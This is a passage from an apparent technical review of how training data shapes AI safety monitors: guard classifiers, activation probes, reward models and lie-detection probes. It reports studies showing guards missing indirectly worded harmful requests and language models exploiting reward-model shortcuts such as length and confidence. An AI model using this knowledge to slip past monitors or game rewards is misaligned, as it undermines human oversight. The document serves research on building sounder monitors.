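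Individual words also affected the probes. On XSTest, a test of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues also report that a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was right on 84% to 100% of prompts from familiar collections. This is weaker evidence, because it shows that words are enough to separate those collections but not that the probes rely on them.

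### Identity terms and early attempts at filtering

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in a toxic-comment classifier trained on discussions between Wikipedia editors. Words such as "gay" were much more common in the toxic comments than in the rest, and the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in which people stated their identity. Dixon and colleagues added only harmless examples, and only for the affected words, using passages from Wikipedia articles. This reduced the bias with little effect on overall performance.

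*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested the opposite approach of removing data. In the tweets it used, swear words, identity terms and features of African American English were all associated with the label "toxic". Automatic filters selected smaller training sets according to how easily a model could predict each tweet's label. Filtering weakened some of the associations, but the resulting classifiers still relied on them. Correcting the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues had a language model translate tweets from African American English into more standard English and used the translations to revise labels that seemed to depend on dialect. If annotators have marked harmless tweets as toxic because of their dialect, the bias is in the labels, and a filter that relies on those labels may keep the wrong tweets.

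Later pruning results on CivilComments were also discouraging, because random selection beat selecting examples by difficulty in nearly every comparison. Developers of guard models more often follow Dixon and colleagues and add "hard negatives", which are harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. Whether this helps depends on the rest of the training set.

### Retraining a guard with different harmful and harmless sides

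In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and had a language model write versions that stated the same aim indirectly, directly or bluntly. Gemma-4-31B, the model that the monitors were meant to protect, answered 340 of the indirect versions and only 12 of the blunt ones. The monitors also did worse on the indirect versions. Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guard model, flagged 40% of them and 99% of the blunt ones.

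Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept the other 197 for testing. Each version of the training set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless rows. After training, Karne reset each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The differences between the retrained guards therefore can't come from the ratio of labels or a more lenient threshold.

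In the table, "indirect recall" is the share of indirect test requests that the guard caught, counting only the 105 that Gemma answered. "Other recall" is the average recall over 24 sets of harmful requests from other sources. The last two columns show false alarms on harmless prompts that are worded indirectly and on harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words.

| Arm | Harmful side | Harmless side | Indirect recall | Other recall | False alarms, indirect | False alarms, alarming |
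|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No retraining | No retraining | 24% | 44% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| B | Original wording | Ordinary prompts | 42% | 46% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| B + hard negatives | Original wording | Ordinary prompts and hard negatives | 4% | 33% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| C | Three wordings | Ordinary prompts | 98% | 64% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| D | Three wordings | Ordinary requests in three wordings | 89% | 55% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
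| D + hard negatives | Three wordings | As in D, and hard negatives | 91% | 44% | about 2% | 8.3% |
| E | Three wordings | Alarming requests in three wordings | 40% | 18% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| F | Three wordings | D's and E's harmless sides | 90% | 53% | 1.3% | 6.8% |
| G | Three wordings | As in F, with more alarming requests | 88% | 51% | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| H | Three wordings | As in F, with a penalty for changing scores | 88% | 52% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

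Arms B and C contain the same 450 harmful requests and so cover the same topics, but C words each request in three ways. The added wordings raised recall on the indirect set from 42% to 98%, and on the other sets from 46% to 64%. The harmful training examples could stay narrow in topic as long as their wording varied.

However, the guard wrongly flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Karne attributes this to the training data, in which only harmful texts were indirect, so the guard treated indirectness as a sign of harm. The guard may also have learned to recognize the style of the language model that rewrote the requests, since in arm C that model had written most of the harmful texts and none of the harmless ones. The gain on the 24 other sets suggests that the guard learned more than that style.

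Arm D removes both cues by treating the harmless side the same way. It replaces Arm C's 1,350 ordinary prompts with 450 ordinary requests, each worded three ways. False alarms on indirect prompts fell to 1.1%, even though the harmless side covers a third as many requests. Recall on the other sets also fell, from 64% to 55%, but stayed above the original guard's 44%.

### When the harmless side is too narrow

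Arm E differs from D only in its harmless requests, all 450 of which contain a word that suggests harm, like the question about killing a Python process. These should teach a guard to ignore such words, and false alarms on XSTest did fall to 0.3%. But indirect recall dropped to 40%, and recall on the other sets to 18%, less than half that of the original guard.

Indirect recall fell because arm E's harmless examples included no ordinary requests. After training on arm E, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts a score near the maximum of 1. To limit false alarms to 1%, Karne had to raise the threshold to 0.9995, and most harmful requests then scored below it. Arm F added D's ordinary requests back to the harmless side, and indirect recall returned to 90%. The guard needs ordinary prompts in its training data to learn to give them low scores, even if they look too easy to be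 useful.

Karne found a milder version of the problem in an earlier set of experiments, which used ordinary prompts from OpenAssistant as the harmless data and WildChat to set the threshold. Every threshold rose above 0.99, and arm B did worse than the original guard. The harmless data was ordinary in both cases, but it came from a different source than the prompts used to set the threshold.

Hard negatives caused a different failure. Karne added 1,350 harmless requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that language models often refuse unnecessarily. Many are indirect and touch on harmful topics. In arm B, where few harmful requests were indirect, indirect recall fell from 42% to 4%. It held up in arm D, where the training set also contained indirect requests labeled harmful. But recall on the other sets fell from 55% to 44%, and on one family of disguised requests it fell from 36% to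 less than 4%. The classifier had learned from the hard negatives to associate a style with the label "safe", and the 450 harmful requests included too few examples of that style to correct this.

Arm G uses 1,500 alarming requests instead of F's 450, and its results are no better. Arm H keeps F's data and adds a penalty for moving a harmless text's score away from the one the original guard gave it. This reduced false alarms on alarming words from 6.8% to 4.8%, with similar recall.

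Karne repeated arms A, B, C, D and H with Llama Guard 3 and found the same pattern. Arm C raised indirect recall from 5% to 99% but gave false alarms on 38% of indirect harmless prompts, and arm D lowered that rate to 1.3%. The finding about arm E rests on one guard and three training runs, but chance is unlikely to explain it, given the size of the effect and the recovery in arm F.

### False alarms that move instead of disappearing

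Activation probes show a similar effect when most of their harmless examples are of one type. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained probes on the activations of 15 language models. Their largest training set had 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests, and nearly four fifths of the harmless ones came from benchmarks of requests that sound harmful or that models tend to refuse by mistake.

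The test set contained reworded requests, including 236 harmless ones with alarming words and 300 harmless ones written in the style of disguised attacks. Mishra and colleagues compared each probe with the language model's own refusals. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused, then counted how many harmful requests each caught. When they set the threshold using only the harmless requests with alarming words, a linear probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the model refused. At that threshold, it also flagged 59% of the harmless requests in disguised style, while the model refused about 4%. When they set the threshold using both types of harmless request, the probe caught no more harmful requests than the model refused.

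The probe had learned from the harmless training examples to tolerate alarming words but not the disguised style. A developer who tested it only on alarming words would have concluded that the narrow set of harmless examples worked very well.

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether a wider range of harmful prompts improves Latent Guard, an existing monitor. Latent Guard averages the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then checks which average a new prompt is closer to. The original method draws the harmful prompts from a pool that also includes requests the language model answered and refused requests from another benchmark. Adding these requests to the pool changed the AUROC on reworded prompts by at most 0.006.

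This near-zero effect is weak evidence against variety, because enrichment barely changed the data. The models answered so few harmful requests that, for 14 of the 15 models, refused requests still made up at least 95% of the harmful examples. Latent Guard may also be unable to use variety, because it uses only the average of each class, whereas a linear probe can learn which differences between examples matter for the label. Going from 100 to 2,000 examples per class raised Latent Guard's AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.65, while a linear probe trained on the larger set reached 0.81.

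### The ratio of safe to unsafe examples

The ratio of safe to unsafe training examples matters separately from their content. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), moving from an even split to twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones made the guard call some borderline texts safe that it had previously called unsafe. The log-odds calculation used earlier predicts this, because doubling the number of safe examples adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds of "safe" for every text. If a text had a 60% chance of being unsafe, its odds of being unsafe fall from 1.5 to 0.75, which is a 43% chance. A clearly harmful text at 99% falls only to 98%.

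The Qwen Team used this effect to find ambiguous examples. They split the training data in half, trained guards with different ratios on one half, and had them label the other half. When the permissive and strict guards labeled a text differently, the team gave it a third label, "controversial".

In the simple calculation, a change in ratio shifts every text's log-odds by the same amount, so a developer can undo it by moving the threshold. The failures in Karne's experiments are harder to repair, because no threshold can correct a guard that scores ordinary prompts above harmful ones.

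### Matched pairs inside very large training sets

The Qwen Team added pairs of prompts to their training data that address the weakness Wang and colleagues found. For an unsafe prompt such as "How to make a bomb", the team generated a safe one with the same structure, "How to make a cake", so that a classifier could not predict the label from the phrasing. These pairs were part of a set of 1.19 million examples that covered many topics and languages.

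*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method on a larger scale. Its guard model receives a text and a question about it, such as whether the text promotes violence, and answers yes or no. The training set has about 54 million examples, mostly from public collections that define harm differently. Asking a specific question makes it possible to train on these collections together, much as naming the categories did in Edman and colleagues' hate-speech experiments.

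About 4.4 million of the examples come from generated pairs. A language model rewrites a harmless text so that it violates one policy but not a closely related one, then writes a question about each policy. The same text therefore appears once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", so the guard can't predict the answer from the text alone and has to compare the text with the question.

Calvi and colleagues compared guards trained with and without the generated examples, using a validation set of policies organized and named differently from those in training:

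| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| Public collections and generated pairs | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |

The F1 gain of 23.3 points overstates how much better the guard became at identifying violations. About 62% of the validation examples were violations, so a guard that flagged every example would have an F1 of about 77. Much of the gain came from flagging more examples, though accuracy also rose, from 62.7% to 77.6%. The same language models generated both the training pairs and the validation set, which may also have contributed to the gain. On Aegis v2, an established safety benchmark, training on the generated pairs lowered F1 slightly, from 88.5 to 87.1.

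The final guard combines the weights of both versions with those of a general-purpose model. It recovered most of the loss on Aegis v2 and raised F1 on the validation set to 88.7. It reached an F1 of 91.3 on a separate test set generated by different language models, so its ability to apply new policies does not depend on recognizing one generator's style.

Calvi and colleagues also removed public examples whose label disagreed with another language model's judgment. They did not measure the effect of this filter separately. It should remove many labeling errors, but if the checking model reacts to alarming words, the filter could also discard correctly labeled harmless texts that contain them, which are the most useful examples for training a guard to stop relying on those words.

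### Covering more kinds of attack

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) argue that coverage of different attacks matters more than model size. They built a detector from small neural networks and changed the training data between versions. The first version had an F1 of only 46 on an unseen collection. Stronger regularization later added 4.8 points without new data, a gain they considered marginal. When they had to remove several sources for licensing reasons, F1 fell by about 16 points, and longer training recovered only 2.3 points.

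Removing those sources may also have reduced the number of examples, so the drop may not be purely an effect of coverage. But on a common test of 50 prompts, F1 fell from 87 to 74 after Neves and colleagues added four more collections of attacks. With so few prompts, a handful of different answers could change F1 a lot, so this does not show that the added collections did harm. For a later version, they undersampled the data until the labels were equally common. Precision rose by 3.4 points, but recall fell by 41, and the detector missed many more subtle attacks.

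Fomin's benchmark is a larger test of coverage. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain openly harmful requests. When Fomin left them out of training one at a time, accuracy on the left-out requests was 71.1%. Leaving out both reduced it to 44.6%, so training on a second source of the same kind of harm helped considerably. For two other categories of attack, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about a point more than leaving out one source.

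In one case, accuracy on a collection of attacks contained in emails rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also left the two other collections in its category out of training. The probe was supposed to learn the same type of attack from those two collections, but it apparently learned something that misled it on the emails.

### Which side can be narrow

If the harmful training data lacks a category, such as fraud, the guard may miss fraud but can still catch other kinds of harm. A gap in the harmless data can reduce recall on every kind of harm, because texts in a common style that is missing from the data may receive high scores, and the developer must then raise the threshold for every text. In arm E, a problem with 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts reduced recall on all kinds of harmful requests. If false alarms are limited to 1%, even a style that makes up a few percent of harmless traffic can determine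 the threshold.

The harmless training examples therefore have to cover many styles, but they don't need to include many examples of each. They need to include ordinary prompts from the setting where the monitor will run, as well as harmless texts that share the wording of the harmful ones. In Arm D, 450 ordinary requests were enough, though the guard had already been trained on more than a million examples. A developer who trains a classifier from scratch may need far more.

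The harmful training examples can cover few distinct requests if each appears in several wordings, as in arm C. Missing categories are a bigger problem, as the results for AdvBench and HarmBench show. The examples can also focus on one type of harm if the monitor only has to detect that type, like the cyberattack probes of Kramár and colleagues. Even then, the monitor can learn to treat any style that occurs only in the harmful examples as a sign of harm, so a developer who adds a new style of attack also needs harmless texts in that style.

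## Reward models trained on curated or larger preference data

Reward models learn from comparisons, so their shortcuts differ from those of guard models. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the prompt's source alone can't indicate which answer was preferred. A shortcut has to come from a difference between the answers, such as length, formatting or which language model wrote them.

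### How length becomes part of the reward

Developers train a reward model by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, which follows from the probability formula given earlier. For one pair it is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is ln 2, or 0.693, when both answers have the same score, and it approaches zero as the chosen answer's lead grows.

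Suppose a reward model can use only two properties: whether an answer is correct, which adds *a* points, and its length, which adds *b* points per 100 words. The training data has 1,000 pairs of equally correct answers in which one is 100 words longer, and annotators chose the longer one 600 times. The average loss on these pairs is

$$-0.6\,\ln\sigma(b) - 0.4\,\ln\sigma(-b)$$

The average loss is lowest when σ(*b*) = 0.6, so *b* = ln 1.5 = 0.41. The loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.673, but that is enough for training to make the reward depend on length. In another 1,000 pairs, the answers are equally long and only one is correct. Annotators chose the correct one 800 times, so *a* = ln 4 = 1.39. No training pair differed in length by more than 100 words, but a wrong answer that is 400 words longer than a correct one now gains 1.62 points for length and loses 1.39 for being wrong, so it scores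 higher.

The annotators may have had a good reason to choose longer answers, such as completeness, but the loss is the same whatever the reason. Ten times as many pairs with the same proportions would give the same *b*. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a similar limit in robotics, where standard methods improved little with more comparisons because the extra data reinforced the spurious features. Discarding 200 of the 600 pairs in which the longer answer won, a form of undersampling, would set *b* to zero.

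### Length and style in real preference data

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cues in 2,500 pairs from a collection that the company Skywork released in 2024. When only one answer contained a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

They then tested four reward models trained on this collection. GPT-4o rewrote answers to add one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. They scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs but disagreed with people in only about 15%. People usually preferred the lists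 too, so a stylistic preference is not always a shortcut.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify slight imbalances in their training data. The training loss may explain why. If 54.4% of annotators' choices favor jargon, the bonus for jargon is only about 0.18 points, but that bonus decides every comparison between otherwise equal answers.

A cue such as length can also raise scores on one topic and lower them on another. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave lower scores to longer answers to math problems. A developer who checks only the average effect of length across all topics could miss opposite biases in math and conversation.

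### Cleaning millions of preference pairs

In 2024, many of the best open reward models were trained on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs, which included the earlier curated dataset HelpSteer2. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used those 80,000 pairs only as a starting point. They gathered 40 million public pairs from more than 40 sources and kept 26 million.

The first stage of curation had eight rounds and produced about 1 million pairs. Human annotators checked some of them, using a search engine to check factual claims and a language model to run code. A group of language models labeled many more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team then trained a reward model on the machine-labeled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. They retrieved up to eight similar unlabeled pairs for the next round for each pair the model got wrong, but only one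 for each pair it got right with 90% confidence.

The second stage needed no human work. A pair could keep its original label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, also tested whether labels were believable.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of curation on an early version of their dataset, which had 16 million pairs. Without curation, adding 12 million pairs did not improve the reward model over one trained on the starting data alone. With curation, scores kept rising as the data grew, and the largest gains came in the second stage, which added the most pairs. In the final training run on this version, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on only 1.8% of the data, about 290,000 pairs, had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the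 previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The 290,000 pairs came from the same broad mixture as the rest, so that result doesn't show that narrow data helps. The evidence suggests that the improvement came from better labels. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues took pairs that curation had discarded, swapped the chosen and rejected answers and added them back, the reward model improved again. In the final version, this raised the average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The discarded text was useful with its labels reversed, so removing variety can't explain the benefit of curation.

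How people checked the labels also mattered. In a comparison on three similar subsets, a reward model scored 71.0 with the starting data. Its score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, 72.1 when they also had a description of what a good answer needed, and 74.2 when they could use search engines and other tools. In a separate test, filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

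The curated data also made reward models less sensitive to style. The RM-Bench benchmark pairs correct and incorrect answers written in different styles. The correct answer is more elaborate in the easy condition, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the hard condition. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 2024, 27 billion parameters | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
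| Previous best open model, 70 billion | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion, built on Qwen3 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion, built on Llama 3.1 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The Llama version with flipped pairs added | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The 2024 model did worse than guessing when style and correctness conflicted. The two versions trained on the same 26 million pairs but built on different language models differ by 16 points in the hard condition, so the data does not account for all of the improvement.

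### When a quality filter narrows the topics

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The reward is then implicit. It is the extent to which training has made an answer more likely:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the trained model gives to answer *y* for prompt *x*, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability before training, and β is a constant. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, so it can learn the same cues from the same pairs.

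*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public DPO datasets and scored every answer with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the chosen answer outscored the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements between labels and scores must be reward model errors, but others probably reflect wrong labels or nearly identical answers.

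They then built a smaller dataset from all five. The first version kept only pairs that had a well-written prompt, a fairly high-scoring chosen answer and a label that matched the reward model's ranking. It had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. A Llama model trained on it averaged 54.2 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0 for one trained on TuluDPO, but it did worse on instruction following, coding and the harder of two math tests.

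The filter had reduced the share of requests for information from 48.6% in TuluDPO to 28.5% in the filtered set. Djuhera and colleagues added 17,000 math and coding pairs, then 3,000 requests for information and reasoning problems whose prompts were only of average quality. The Llama model's average rose to 55.4 after the first addition and 56.0 after the second, and it now beat the model trained on TuluDPO in all three weak areas. The final set was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but it drew on more sources, and its last gain came from relaxing the quality filter to cover more kinds of request.

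Filtering preference pairs by whether a reward model agrees with them has the same weakness as Shieldstral's label filter. A reward model that favors long answers will tend to reject pairs in which people chose the shorter answer. Skywork's human-checked pairs protect somewhat against this, but a filter based on a single reward model has no such protection.

### Preference pairs from only two language models

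A cheaper way to create preference data is to have a large and a small language model answer every prompt and to label the large model's answer as chosen. In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), showed how this lets stylistic cues into DPO training. Let *p*<sub>c</sub> and *p*<sub>r</sub> be the shares of the large and small models' answers that have some irrelevant feature, such as bold type. If the models write independently, the best rule that uses only this feature identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

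$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If the large model uses bold type in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, guessing from bold type alone identifies the large model's answer 75% of the time, however many pairs the developer generates. The reward model can still learn to rely on bold type when the difference reverses between topics. If the large model uses it 40 percentage points more often in math and 40 points less often in coding, bold type seems useless overall, but guesses based on it are right 70% of the time within each topic.

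With a pool of generators, the difference *p*<sub>c</sub> − *p*<sub>r</sub> varies from pair to pair and can change sign, so the formula uses its average. If differences of +0.5, −0.2 and −0.3 are equally common, they average to zero and the feature no longer predicts the label. The pool removes the cue only if the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool. If better models generally write longer answers, length will predict the label however many models contribute.

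Curci and colleagues tested this on a DPO dataset whose original answers came from many models, with a language model as judge. They kept the prompts and generated new answers with five different pairs of models. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the chosen answer was longer 81% to 87% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. The OLMo pairs had no such length bias, but a classifier that saw only formatting could still distinguish one pair's answers to math problems with an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC reached 1.00 for another pair of models.

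They also built two datasets that mixed generators without a judge. One used seven models from the single-pair experiments, and the other used nine models ranked by their benchmark scores. The table shows the average change on seven benchmarks after DPO, in percentage points:

| Trained model | One pair of generators (average of five) | Seven generators | Nine generators | Original data, with judge |
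|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The single pairs did worst or nearly worst for every model. The original data's large advantage can't all come from its variety of generators, because a judge also decided which answer was better. The seven-generator column is a fairer test, since the same models wrote the single-pair data. Mixing them added only about 0.2 points on average, which could be chance. The nine-generator set gained more, but it also used new models and a different way of ranking them.

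The formula describes the data, so it also applies to preference pairs for an explicit reward model, but the training results are only for DPO. The formula also shows that the number of generators matters less than their roles. Data from a single model would be even narrower, but the writer's identity could not predict the label, as in the matched replies of Lenin and colleagues.

### Rewritten answers and answers to other questions

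Several groups have edited preference pairs to try to weaken stylistic cues. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as vagueness, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The new pairs had the feature only in the rejected answer, so training could teach the opposite shortcut, for example that lists are bad. Karne's guard models similarly learned to treat indirect wording as harmful.

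Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, developed a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites a weak answer to improve one of them or a strong answer to worsen one. Improved answers are labeled as chosen and worsened answers as rejected, so signs of rewriting poorly predict the label.

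Rewriting for accuracy may also change the length, which would leave a cue. Crome therefore takes the same two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta) + \ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is lowest when Δ = 0. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so a reward model that still favors the longer one pays a penalty. The developer doesn't have to know in advance that length is a problem.

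With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, reached 83.5%. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety questions (84.1% against 73.1%), but it did worse on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

Srivastava and colleagues also tested a version that compares two answers directly, using inputs with paraphrases, irrelevant text and other changes that preserve meaning. Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But Crome's accuracy fell by 19.8% between the ordinary test and the altered one, nearly as much as RRM's 21.5%, so most of its lead comes from higher accuracy on the ordinary test. Every version trained with tie pairs was more robust than one trained with only the upgraded and degraded answers.

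*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trains a reward model for code, also uses answers to other problems, but as the rejected answers in preference pairs instead of as ties. Such an answer may be clean, working code, so the reward model has to compare it with the problem to reject it. The paper's main ablations don't measure the effect of these pairs separately.

Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler on 24,000 contest problems with verified tests, and trained another version on problems with machine-written tests. When they used each version to train a language model, the model trained with the verified-data version did better on all three benchmarks reported, for example scoring 16.0% against 11.6% on CodeForces problems. The evidence for strict labels is weaker. Counting a program as correct only if it passed every test gave an average of 38.6%, compared with 37.9% when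 programs that passed more than 70% of tests also counted, and the looser rule did better on two of four benchmarks.

Developers can also keep every pair and reduce the influence of suspicious ones. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, remove surface features such as formatting from the chosen answer and measure how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. If *s* is the average change plus a penalty for any reversal, the pair's weight in training is

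$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

A pair whose lead falls from 2.0 to 1.6 when its list is converted to plain text would get a weight of 0.6. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in RM-Bench's hard condition rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, the level expected from guessing. A Qwen3 model of the same size trained on Skywork's curated data reached 67.9%.

Weights fixed before training lowered accuracy in the hard condition to 38.5%, below the accuracy of training without weights. The improvement came from weights that changed as the model learned. A developer who deletes suspicious pairs in advance has to judge them before knowing which shortcuts the reward model will learn.

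### A shift that the reward model creates

People who write to a chatbot may change their behavior because of a guard model, but a reward model changes its own inputs much more directly. Developers use it to train a language model, and the language model then writes more of whatever scores well. If training has a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best possible result gives each answer a probability of

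$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. In the length example, an extra 500 words adds 2.03 points. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of such an answer by *e*<sup>4.06</sup>, or about 58. If these long answers were 1% of the original model's output and all others scored alike, they would become about 37%. The reward model's errors grow more common because they are errors in the language model's favor.

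Zhu and colleagues found that two reward models with similar scores on a fixed test can differ much more in how well they train a language model. On RM-Bench's coding questions, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 73.6% and CodeScaler 76.9%. When each was used to train the same language model, the language model averaged 29.3% on coding benchmarks with Skywork and 38.6% with CodeScaler. On a larger set of problems, training with Skywork collapsed as the answers grew extremely long. CodeScaler had additional safeguards against malformed code, but adding them to Skywork closed only part of the gap. CodeScaler's training data may also have helped, because its answers came from a language model partway through reinforcement learning and so resembled those CodeScaler would later score.

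Correcting for one known shortcut in a reward model can lead the trained model to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a Skywork-Reward-V2 model and subtracted points for length. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the Llama model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Shorter answers leave less room for expressing doubt, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

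Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the bias or lowered the true quality. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. In the proof, changing only the starting language model, with the same reward model and test data, leads to outcomes ranging from success to failure. The developer therefore has to examine answers produced by optimizing against the corrected reward and measure features besides the one they corrected. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with all the evidence needed.

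This makes some kinds of narrow data riskier for reward models than for other monitors. For example, any monitor trained only on short texts is unprepared for long ones. A guard with this gap fails when a user happens to send a long text. But if a reward model happens to score long answers well, training will push the language model toward them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) argues more generally that limited preference data can't distinguish the true reward from incorrect alternatives that fit the same comparisons.

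Matched pairs avoid this problem if the set as a whole includes short, long, plain and elaborate answers, and adds new answers from the language model as it changes. A reward model's errors are under much less optimization pressure when it only chooses among a few answers from a fixed language model, so its developer can restrict the training data more safely.

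## Lie and deception probes compared by training set

A lie detector for a language model has to flag statements that the model itself represents as false. The wording of an answer often doesn't reveal this, so researchers train probes on the model's activations for true and false answers. Most of these probes are linear and differ mainly in their training sets, which range from two short answers to nearly 130,000. This allows a fairly direct comparison of narrow and broad data.

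### How the training contrast sets a probe's direction

To fit a linear probe, a developer represents each labeled answer by its activations at one layer and one token position, a list of numbers **x**. The simplest method subtracts the average for false answers from the average for true ones:

$$\boldsymbol\theta = \boldsymbol\mu_{\text{true}} - \boldsymbol\mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score} = \boldsymbol\theta\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

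The other common method, logistic regression, adjusts the weights until the probe's predictions fit the training labels as well as possible.

The choice of layer and token matters because a model's activations hold different information at different layers and tokens. To choose where to fit their probes, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran a Llama 2 model on a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced individual activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto. In certain layers, replacing an activation at the claim's last word or the punctuation after it moved the model toward answering "true". The model has processed the whole claim by that point, so they fitted their probes there.

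The direction **θ** contains every average difference between the two sets of answers, including differences that have nothing to do with truth. Suppose a true answer shifts the activations by **a** and a false one by −**a**. Obeying an instruction shifts them by **c** and disobeying it by −**c**, and the two shifts are perpendicular. If every true answer in training obeys and every false one disobeys, then **θ** = 2(**a** + **c**). Measured from the midpoint between the classes, a true answer that disobeys gets the score

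$$2(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{c})\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{c}) = 2\left(\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert^2\right)$$

and a false answer that obeys gets the opposite score. The squared lengths act as feature strengths, and the stronger feature wins. If obedience shifts the activations twice as far as truth does, the two scores are −6 and +6 (with **a** of length 1), and the probe ranks these answers backwards after doing perfectly in training. In the earlier log-odds calculation, the more reliable cue won. Here both cues are perfectly reliable in training, so the outcome depends on how the language model represents them.

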